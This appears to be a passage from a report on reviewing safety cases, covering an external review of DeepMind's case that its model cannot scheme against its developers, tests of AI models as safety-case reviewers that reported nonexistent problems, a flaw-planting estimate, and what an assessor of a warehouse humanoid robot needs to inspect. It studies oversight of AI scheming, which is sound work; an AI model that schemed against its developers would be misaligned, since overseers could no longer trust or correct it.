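There is little research on how well reviewers find flaws in safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model could not scheme against its developers. Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team reported an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, unresolved defeaters and problems with the evidence. The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps, but nobody knows how many they missed.

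Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested four AI models as reviewers of safety cases and other assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, though all four have long since been replaced. The models found some real problems, but they also reported problems that didn't exist and gave advice too general to use. The team concluded that people still had to check the reviews.

An owner can measure how well reviewers find flaws by planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose reviewers find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the safety case has about 20 genuine flaws, and reviewers have missed about six. Planted flaws are probably easier to find, so both numbers are likely to be higher.

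### What an assessor must be able to inspect

Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and safety cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues mention one for an air traffic control system that exceeds 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such a case may check the presentation and never get to the reasoning. The GSN standard's review process has four stages: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the argument contains enough to judge, and then try to defeat it. An owner who pays for a review should make sure that most of the time goes into the last stage.

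Lee and colleagues want an independent validator to check that the evidence is authentic and that the safety measures keep working over time. This takes more than a polished summary. For the warehouse humanoid, the assessor needs access to:

- the full argument, including defeaters that the maker considers resolved;
- the hazard log and its history, so that deleted rows remain visible;
- raw records of all trials, including those that evaluators stopped early;
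- the exact software and model versions, with the data used to train and test them;
- the stop chain down to the balance software, which a component certificate may leave out;
- near-miss reports, and the workers who wrote them;
- the robot itself, in the aisles where it will work.

The AI Act's assessment procedure is already a step in this direction. Locherer and colleagues write that an approval body can examine the datasets, ask for more evidence, get access to the model and require retraining if the model doesn't meet the requirements. They also warn that too few bodies may be qualified to do this for AI.

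Assessors should also run their own tests. One established test of a safety sensor checks whether it detects a black cylinder. A network could learn to recognise that cylinder perfectly and still miss people, so Locherer and colleagues suggest that approval bodies create realistic test data that the maker has never seen. In the warehouse, the assessor could bring new dummies, choose the postures on the day and trigger stops without warning.

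An assessor's independence also depends on who pays them and how. The maker normally pays, and an assessor who often rejects safety cases may lose customers. The warehouse owner can reduce this pressure by choosing the assessor, paying a fee that does not depend on the verdict, and requiring the full report, including the objections the maker disputes.
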